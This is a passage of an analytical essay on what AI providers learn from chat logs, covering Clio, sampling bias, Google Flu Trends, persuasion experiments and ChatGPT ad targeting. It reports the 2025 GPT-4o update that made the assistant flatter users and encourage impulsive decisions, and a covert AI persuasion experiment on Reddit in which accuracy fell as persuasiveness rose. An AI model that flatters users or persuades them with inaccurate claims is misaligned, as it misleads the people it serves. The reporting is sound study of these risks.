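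A badly worded question can do more damage. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer for every conversation, even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. In Anthropic's invented example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might conclude that someone asking for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if Claude were asked what holds people back, it would report hesitation in people who had none, unless the question allowed the answer "nothing". Analysts may not notice these errors because they normally can't read the chats. Anthropic removed one question from an outside team's results because it suspected this kind of error.

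Clio's privacy protections are also imperfect. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that got a local copy of the system to leak personal details.

### What the providers have counted

Most studies published by providers describe what people use assistants for and when. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations with Microsoft's consumer Copilot into about 300 combinations of topic and purpose. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour. Philosophy and religion rose in the ranking late at night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day.

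Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* tracks Claude use by the hour. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They fell sharply on 16 April. Conversations about starting a business were most common at weekends.

A tax office or a search company could have guessed much of this. The figures matter more because they show that a provider can follow a whole population's concerns from hour to hour, at little cost and without asking people questions.

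A few studies come closer to showing how people think and work. For the same June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Those who delegated the most to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks, but were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. A pollster could have collected the opinions and a software company could have collected the usage data, but few organisations can link the two. *AI in the Enterprise*, a Microsoft study (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classifies what people do with the company's workplace assistant. Writing was the most common use, but people also used it for decision-making and strategy.

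*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), by Stanford researchers working with Anthropic, used Clio to rate how people worked with Claude, including how gradually they revealed a request's context. In more than half of the conversations, users delegated tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Legal and financial questions were the most likely to involve such tasks. If that holds for other assistants, much of what providers store concerns important decisions.

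OpenAI can also track how the same people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its paper *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of new accounts. After six months, users sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

The table lists the size and dates of the main samples, including those for OpenAI's large September 2025 study and for Signals, its regularly updated public statistics. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the 2025 sample as 1.5 million conversations, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives a more exact count. The Signals figures come from OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* and cover an early release; the series now runs to September 2026. The figures for Anthropic's March index come from PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, and those for its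 November study of scientific research come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Study | Sample | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2025 | 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| OpenAI, Signals | 1.8 million conversations, 100,000 from each month | July 2024 to December 2025 |
| Anthropic, Economic Index, March 2026 | 1 million conversations | 5 to 12 February 2026 |
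| Anthropic, research use | 207,049 sessions | Published November 2026 |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | 37.5 million conversations, about 144,000 a day | 7 January to 25 September 2025 |
| Microsoft, workplace Copilot Chat | About 5.5 million sessions | Published May 2026 |

### Sample size and bias

These samples are small fractions of what the companies hold, but for most purposes a larger sample would add almost nothing. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people. If people are split evenly on a question, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for a random poll of 1,000 and about 0.03 points for 10 million users.

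The formula covers only random sampling error. Suppose a provider wants to know what the whole country thinks, and its users differ from the country by 2 points on the question. This bias is the same with a thousand users or a billion. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error (the margin divided by 1.96). That is about 1.6 points for the poll and 2.0 for the 10 million users. A truly random sample of 625 people would be as accurate as the 10 million. Real polls are also biased, because many people refuse to answer, so the poll's advantage is smaller in practice.

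The people who use an assistant can be a very unrepresentative sample. In Anthropic's June survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Suppose 60% of people in those jobs agree with some statement, and 40% of everyone else. The survey would show 46% agreement, but the figure for the whole workforce would be about 41%. Anthropic could correct this by giving programmers less weight, since it knows which respondents they are. It would be harder to correct for differences within an occupation, for example if nurses who use Claude are more restless than nurses who don't.

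OpenAI's early Signals data also excluded users who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations. The public figures therefore leave out the people most careful about privacy, and probably some of the most sensitive conversations.

Large logs are much better than polls for studying small groups. If one adult in a hundred is a nurse, a poll of 1,000 adults reaches about ten nurses, too few to draw conclusions about nurses in general. At the same rate, 10 million users would include 100,000 nurses, giving a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The bias remains, but a hospital chain or a union might still pay for a slightly biased answer when the alternative is no answer. A company could count complaints about a competitor's product in the same way.

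Trends are also easier to estimate, as long as the bias stays constant. If users are always 2 points more restless than the public, the error cancels when the provider subtracts last month's figure from this month's. But the mix of users keeps changing. Between January and September 2025, programming became less common in Copilot conversations, while society, culture and history became more common. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that existing users may have broadened their habits and that less technical people may have joined. An analyst who ignored the newcomers could mistake this change for the public losing interest in programming.

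### Google Flu Trends

Google ran into these problems with an earlier kind of log. In 2008 it launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the current level of flu in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures after a delay of a week or two. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common search terms with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that matched best.

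*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes what went wrong. The system missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the usual flu season. Google revised it, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the CDC's figure for doctor visits with flu-like illness. A simple projection from the CDC's slightly outdated reports was more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

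One problem was that the engineers were matching 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some terms would fit by coincidence. Searches for high-school basketball, for instance, follow the flu season because both happen in winter. Lazer and colleagues also suspected changes to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and diagnoses. These suggestions probably led more people to search for flu-related terms whether or not they had flu.

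A language model can avoid some of this because it can usually distinguish a parent describing a feverish child from someone asking about a flu story in the news, which a count of search terms cannot do. But a chat product is likely to affect its own data more than a search engine does, because the assistant takes part in the conversation. If an update makes the assistant ask worried employees whether they have considered leaving, more of them will write about leaving, and the provider could mistake the effect of its update for a change in the labour market.

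Lazer and colleagues also found that Google's estimates combined with the CDC's reports were more accurate than either alone. A provider that checks its logs against surveys or official statistics could gain a modest lead, of days or weeks, over people who wait for the statistics, but it would need that outside data to do so.

### Learning which replies work

The provider can experiment as well as observe, as Facebook did with its users' news feeds. Suppose an assistant asks half of the people who mention leaving a job about money, and asks the other half what would make them stay. If a computer picks the question at random for each person, the two groups will be alike on average in every other respect, so any later difference between them beyond chance comes from the questions.

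Larger groups make the comparison much more precise. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points. With 5 million in each, it is about 0.06 points, so the provider could detect an effect on one person in a thousand. The bias that distorts population estimates matters little here, because both groups come from the same users and the provider wants to know how those users react. Chat logs are therefore much better for measuring how the assistant's replies affect its users than for finding out what a country thinks.

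However, the provider can learn only from results recorded in its logs, such as a thumbs-up, another message or a return visit the next day, and the nurse's resignation may never appear there.

The last step is to train the model on the results. Developers commonly do this with a *reward signal*, a score that determines which of the model's replies training makes more likely. If the score includes users' reactions, training will push the model toward whatever pleased them, even if no one understands why.

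On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update unintentionally made the assistant excessively flattering, as users soon noticed. It praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this signal had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The usual tests had found no problem, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

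At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Most of them had probably never rated a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but other users' ratings changed how the assistant spoke to everyone. This did not require profiles of individual users. A nurse who asked whether she was being unfair to her colleague would have been more likely to hear that she was not, because other people had given that sort of answer a thumbs-up.

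The episode is good evidence that aggregate feedback can change an assistant's behaviour on a huge scale, even when nobody intends it, although OpenAI made several changes in the same update and could not fully separate their effects. It is weaker evidence of power to get people to do what the company wants, because OpenAI didn't want the flattery, users complained loudly, and the company reversed the update within days. A change that users liked and did not notice would have met less resistance, and the trial results suggest that pleasing changes pass tests easily.

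A provider that lost these lessons and its logs could soon relearn the lessons, because it could still test replies on millions of people.

Providers can also use aggregate knowledge to shape a model without training it on any user's words. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff explaining how they used Clio's findings to make Claude refuse fewer reasonable requests. They looked at the topics, then hired people to write new examples on them and had models generate more. A provider that promises not to train on someone's conversations can still do this.

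### Finding abuse

Some harm is visible only across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Clio put them in one large group, staff investigated, and the company banned the accounts. Clio also exposed people reselling access to Claude, and showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs.

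When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Before the 2024 American elections, the company used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and voting, grouped them with Clio and looked for misuse. Most of the election-related activity it removed involved general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

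A provider that refused to look for spammers would be negligent. But the same software can produce either anonymous statistics or a list of accounts, depending on the company's settings and its rules on staff access. Such restrictions can loosen over time. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio's protections against misuse included not analyzing data by geography. By June 2026, Anthropic's economic reports were comparing usage across countries.

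### Who else can use or check the data

Outsiders benefit from the published figures. OpenAI (2026) presents Signals as a resource for workers, teachers and governments planning for AI, and anyone may download and reuse the data. OpenAI publishes only totals for large groups and adds statistical noise, a technique called differential privacy. This protects users, but it also prevents researchers who doubt one of OpenAI's categories from recounting the messages themselves.

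In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used Clio to study questions from three outside groups: the Stanford team, a laboratory at the University of Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, none of which the outside researchers saw. Anthropic could not block unwelcome findings, but it chose the partners, ran the analyses, checked the description of every group of conversations and decided what to share. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the descriptions in each study, mostly to hide ways around its safeguards.

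The alternative is to collect chats independently. WildChat gives people free access to chatbots if they agree to have their conversations recorded, and anyone can read those conversations in full. The collection runs from April 2023 to July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). But Anthropic found that WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, and that questions which worked well on it sometimes gave misleading results on Claude traffic.

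Other researchers ask people to donate their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work, so work accounted for roughly a fifth. OpenAI's global 2025 study put work at 27% of messages. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the donated chats give no reason to think that OpenAI's is badly wrong. Small independent samples can therefore reveal gross errors in a provider's account of what people use its assistant for.

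Outsiders can't see what a provider has learned by varying its replies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that they can hardly use chat data for experiments, because private companies collect and control it. To study how replies affect people, researchers have to recruit volunteers and vary a model's answers themselves, with thousands of participants compared to a provider's millions of users.

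## Does knowing a user's reasoning make persuasion stronger?

A provider can learn what tends to persuade people by testing replies on millions of them. Whether knowing the nurse's own history would help it persuade her further is a separate question. An assistant might persuade her because the model argues well with anyone, because it knows a few facts about her, or because it has a long record of how she thinks. Researchers have studied the first thoroughly, the second fairly well, and the third hardly at all.

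### Arguing with strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, that compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. In three of the experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the results in percentage points.

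| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI that had beaten them still won after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

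An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. But it covered only seven studies, with models no newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The AI's lead seems to come from the amount it can write. Its average message had 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making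 things up.

The persuaders and the people they persuaded were strangers. An assistant could still make 37 claims in a conversation if its provider lost all its logs.

### From opinions to actions

People can change their minds about a policy without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and an email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

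The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that collected the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2, and a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

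Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Similarly, a nurse who already wants to leave her job may need a plan for resigning more than another argument about pay. An AI provider may be able to tell from chat logs which users are already convinced but have not acted, and this could help it influence them.

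The AI was also better at raising money. In the fourth experiment of the study with debaters, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

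*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which more of the effect remained, though after a shorter time. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was still present after a month.

A shift of 1.9 points after most of a year is small, but unusual for a single chat with a median length of 14 minutes. Participants were also paid, and few people would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot otherwise. A provider has an easier task because its users come back on their own, so it can renew an effect before it fades. That advantage comes from control of the channel. Fading also matters less for decisions that are hard to undo, such as the nurse's resignation, since she would already have left her job by the time she found the argument unconvincing.

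### What personal details add

Researchers often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that personalization makes persuasion more effective. In the experiment, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

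The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the facts than when it was a human without them. If ties are set aside, this means GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

However, this comparison changes both the persuader and the information. Testing personalization alone requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. A calculation error led the original paper to report a significant difference here too. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues put the gain in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. By the same conversion, personalized GPT-4 would do better about 60% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The experiment therefore suggests that personalization helps GPT-4 persuade, but doesn't establish it. Human debaters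 who received the six facts did no better than those who didn't.

The much larger *Levers* study had 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, and it tested personalization in three ways. The first put the participant's initial rating, and their own short explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The other two added nine demographic and political details to this information, and used it either to train the model or to select its replies. The table compares the average gain from personalization with gains from other changes.

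| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all three methods combined | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
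| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personalization increased persuasion, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points, but no personalization method added more than 1 point in any experiment. A simple instruction to use evidence added about five times as much as personalization did on average. These results don't contradict those of Salvi and colleagues, whose confidence interval is wide enough to include a small benefit.

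The reply selection in the table uses aggregate knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. In the experiment of the vanished logs, the gain from this selection would disappear. But the researchers paid participants for their conversations, so a campaign with enough money could do the same without owning a popular assistant. Simply training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no clear gain.

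### Mixed results and wrong guesses

Smaller experiments on personalization have had mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored written messages to people's demographic details, even when it had more details. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no evidence that tailored messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

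*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments on political chatbots by Lin and colleagues. In three of them, every chatbot personalized its answers, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth included a group without personalization, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the personalized group. Without such a comparison, researchers can easily credit personalization with persuasion that the model would have achieved anyway.

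In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues had 407 people decide whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant argued against the experts' advice, using the same arguments for everyone. Some versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis. The plain version was the most persuasive. Adding only the analogies or only the praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive, but a version with both did about as well as the plain one. The experiment tested only presentation, since the assistant never chose an argument to suit the person. Explaining a contract to the nurse in terms of hospital wards would likewise change only the presentation.

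Tailoring can also go wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short charity appeals and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. Others matched the opposite traits, so an older, religious, conservative man might see a post meant for a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

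In the first experiment, with 658 people, correct tailoring brought no significant gain over a generic appeal, and wrong tailoring reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The financial penalty therefore appeared only in the first experiment, but in both, people found wrongly tailored AI appeals less convincing than generic ones, and correctly tailored AI appeals no more convincing. Most errors in a real profile would be less extreme than an opposite identity, so a provider would probably face smaller penalties than these in most cases. Still, a provider that can't tell which of its guesses about users are right may do better with a generic message.

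### Why labels are a poor stand-in for doubts

In nearly all of these experiments, the persuader received labels such as age and political party. A label helps only if people with that label need a different argument from everyone else and the persuader knows which one.

Suppose a persuader can give each nurse in a group only one of two arguments for taking a clinic job, one about money and the other about regular hours. Half of the nurses would move 10 points on hearing about money and 4 on hearing about hours, and the other half would do the reverse. A persuader who knows nothing about the nurses will move them 7 points on average, while one who knows each nurse's concern will move them 10. If age predicts the right argument 60% of the time, a persuader who knows only their ages will move them 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4, or 7.6 points on average. Knowing their ages therefore adds 0.6 points, a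 fifth of the 3 points gained by knowing each nurse's concern.

If researchers personalized arguments using only age, they would find a gain of 0.6 and might conclude that personalization hardly matters, although knowing the nurses' actual concerns would add 3. But if the argument about money were best for everyone, even perfect knowledge would add nothing. Weak results from demographic labels are consistent with either case.

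Hackenburg and Margetts suggested similar explanations for the result of their microtargeting experiment. The best case for a policy may depend little on the audience, or GPT-4 may have a poor idea of what people in narrow demographic groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they accepted that their finding did not rule out AI improving personalized persuasion. Teeny expects more from other kinds of data. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, he says chat histories reveal people's private thoughts and feelings, because many people write to a chatbot as if to a confidant.

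### Experiments with real histories

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the same AI is more persuasive with access to a user's long chat history than without it. Several studies come close in some respects.

Researchers at the University of Zurich used real Reddit histories but reduced them to labels. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on a forum where people ask others to change their minds and award a "delta" to comments that do. For some comments, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 18.0% of the personalized comments won a delta, compared with 16.8% of the generic ones and 2.7% of ordinary users' comments. With 478 posts divided among three versions, the margin of error for the difference between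 personalized and generic comments is about 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit. The third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, and only 9.0% of its comments won one, which also suggests that imitating past successes is a poor way to use a log.

The people on the forum had not agreed to take part and did not know they were arguing with an AI. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026). The backlash may help explain why nobody has published a more thorough version.

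*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles for Personalized Persuasiveness Prediction* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used histories from the same forum more fully, but to predict persuasion rather than attempt it. The system read a person's post, searched for relevant earlier writing by that person, and wrote a short profile. Another model then predicted whether a given comment would win a delta.

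With Llama 3.3 70B making the predictions, the profile raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47. It helped much less with ranking a comment that won a delta above one that didn't. Llama did this correctly about 65% of the time without any history and about 68% with the profile, compared with 50% for guessing. The profile slightly lowered GPT-4o mini's ranking accuracy. Three standard ways of summarizing the whole history lowered it too, and they also cut GPT-4o mini's F1 score by more than half.

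Park and colleagues found that which parts of a person's history were useful depended on the topic and on the model making the prediction. For a post about health care, it might help to know whether the person puts individual choice above the common good. A fixed profile would often miss this, so a provider that wanted to predict what would persuade the nurse would need to search her full log again for each subject. This gives the provider a reason to keep raw logs, but the improvement, from 65% to 68%, was small.

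Other research covers repeated conversations with an AI. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a collection of persuasive conversations in which 770 people each debated an AI once a week for four weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared three chatbots over several sessions: one with memory, one personalized through a survey, and a control. People rated all three about equally competent and appropriate, so users may not notice when an assistant draws on what it knows about them.

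In ordinary use, memory may make an assistant more agreeable. Jain and colleagues found that models tended to side with the students in their study more often when given information from the students' chats, and that memory profiles tended to have the largest effect. They measured the models' replies, not the users' opinions. An assistant that sides with the nurse more readily might strengthen the views she already leans toward, but it would be poor at persuading her of something else.

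A company could also build a different kind of memory, a record of its past attempts to persuade a user. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent that argues with the same persona over several years. After each conversation, the agent stores what the persona conceded and which strategies worked and why, then retrieves these notes before the next attempt. The underlying model never changes, so any persuasiveness the notes add comes from stored knowledge, and deleting the notes would remove it.

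### The objection that holds someone back

The best argument that knowing a user's reasoning helps a persuader is that people often have one objection that matters more than the rest. For the nurse, it is the promise to her colleague. A persuader who knew this could suggest that the colleague would surely release her, or could talk only about other things so that she forgets the promise. Her log contains the promise even if she has stopped mentioning it.

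The obvious reply is that the assistant can ask her what would make her stay. That is a natural question from something she has turned to for help, and her answer would be up to date, which a three-month-old chat may not be. Teeny makes a similar point, that chatbots could prompt people to reveal information useful for targeting them.

In the *Levers* study, participants wrote down why they held their opinion, and the personalized model read this before the conversation began. The ordinary model didn't, but it had up to ten turns to find out. The difference in persuasion between the two was less than 1 point, which is some evidence of how much it helps to know someone's reasons in advance rather than discover them along the way. A long log might contain reasons that people would not think to write down, but it would also be older and less relevant than an explanation written minutes earlier.

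One possible explanation is that an AI making 37 claims in a conversation will often answer the crucial objection without knowing which one it is. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why more claims might persuade more people, though they can't confirm it with their data. Careful listening didn't seem to help either. In the *Levers* study, deep canvassing, a strategy that relies on open questions and shared experience, did worse than simply instructing the AI to be persuasive. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who had relied on facts. If changing people's views on policy depended mainly on discovering their hidden objections, these persuaders should have had an advantage.

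These findings weaken the case for a large knowledge advantage in long political conversations. They say less about two other situations.

Knowing a user's reasoning should matter most when the persuader has little room, such as in an advertisement or an assistant's opening line. Suppose there are 12 equally likely reasons why a nurse might not move to the clinic. In a long conversation, a persuader can address all 12. A one-line notification has room for only one, and without her log the persuader would have a 1 in 12 chance of picking the right one. Experiments with short messages have mostly used demographic labels, so they haven't tested this.

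The other is a personal decision. More facts can change someone's mind about a tax, because few people know much about taxes. But the nurse already knows more about her promise than the assistant does, and statistics can't settle whether she should keep it. Although Moore and colleagues' conversations included decisions like hers, the AI had no history with the participants.

Information that people don't state at all may also make persuasion stronger. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations when it received these measurements, compared with 26% when it didn't. Participants were told about the measurements only halfway through the study. The difference is large, but the sample is tiny. In the conversations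 with measurements, the chatbot was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so this instruction may have contributed to the effect. Even if the result holds up, it favours whoever controls the conversation over whoever holds an archive of past ones, because the useful signals arose during the conversation.

### Whom to approach, and when

Most research on personalization asks which argument suits a person. A log might be more useful for choosing the person and the moment.

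If the effect of a conversation falls from about 13 points to 2 within a year, a persuader who talks to someone in the week of the decision would have an advantage of about 11 points over one who did so ten months earlier. That is roughly 25 times the average gain from personalization in the *Levers* study, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the figures come from different experiments on political opinions. The petition experiments also suggest that timing matters, since the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

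The nurse's log shows that she wants to leave and has just asked for a third draft of her letter. When she opens the assistant to write that draft, it can tell from the current conversation that she may be close to a decision, without using the log. But a provider would need the log to contact her first or to sell that opportunity to a staffing agency. It would also have to avoid wrongly flagging too many users, which is hard when few are close to a decision. No experiment seems to have tested how much this kind of timing strengthens persuasion.

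Researchers could directly measure how much a user's history adds to an assistant's persuasiveness. They would recruit people facing a real decision and randomly assign them to the same assistant with no history, with their own history, with a stranger's history, or with an instruction to ask about the user's doubts. They would then check what people had done several weeks later.

Such an experiment would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people per group is 16 × (s ÷ d)², where s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the difference to be detected. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 700 people per group, and detecting a 1-point effect takes 6,400. Four groups of 6,400 would total 25,600 people, and few researchers could persuade that many to share their chat histories. A provider already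 has those histories and could run the test quickly, but it would have little reason to publish an alarming result.

### Persuasion that helps

The same methods can help people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI. Participants first explained in their own words what they believed and why, and the AI responded to the evidence they gave. Caffier and colleagues report that participants' belief fell by about 20% on average and that the effect lasted for two months. The AI learned people's reasons by asking, so it didn't need their chat history.

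In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers were impressed by how far ChatGPT could shift strongly held beliefs, but still thought it too optimistic to expect one conversation to change people who cling to false beliefs. An assistant that remembered which evidence had troubled someone last month might do better, or it might do worse if memory made it more inclined to agree with them.

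Such persuasion can leave people better or worse informed, depending on what the AI tells them. In the *Levers* study, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A provider that rewarded its assistant only for changing minds about conspiracy theories could end up replacing users' false beliefs with other false beliefs.

Using memory to persuade a user is easier to defend when the user chooses the goal. The nurse asked the assistant to argue for staying, and it would argue better if it remembered her promise. If she wanted to give up smoking, she might welcome a reminder of the excuse she gave in to last time, but a provider could use the same information to sell her cigarettes.

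## Advertising and the steering of purchases

A provider could charge a cigarette seller for the chance to reach the nurse when she was likely to give in. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge call such a market an *intention economy*. Companies in it buy and sell signals of what people plan to do, including half-formed plans that a buyer might still change, whereas websites in the more familiar attention economy sell advertisers a few seconds of someone's notice. A social network can show the nurse an advertisement for a clinic because she is a nurse and happens to be scrolling. A seller of intentions would tell clinics that she will probably resign before autumn and let them bid for the chance to reach her.

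Chaudhary and Penn were warning about where the industry might go, and they relied mostly on companies' statements and research projects, not measurements of an existing market. The writer Doc Searls had earlier used the phrase "intention economy" for almost the opposite idea, in which customers control the information about what they want and sellers compete to meet their terms. Search engines already sell advertising based on simple intentions, such as "hospital jobs near me", so chats matter here only if they add to what searches reveal.

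### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it was selling them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Users on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, may see them. OpenAI does not show ads on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, in temporary chats, or to accounts it believes belong to under-18s, according to its FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*. The ads normally appear below the assistant's answer with a label. In October, OpenAI also started testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

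EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* describes how the system picks an ad:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. It is separate from the model that writes the answer.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance, likely engagement, targeting and budget, and whether it complies with OpenAI's rules.
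4. An auction chooses the ad and sets the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

Advertisers influence the matching with "context hints", which describe the conversations they want their ads to appear near. In October 2026 Cox bought two ads for the article on Project Lily and asked for users discussing privacy or current technology. Cox (2026) notes in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that OpenAI treats such hints as guidance rather than exact rules.

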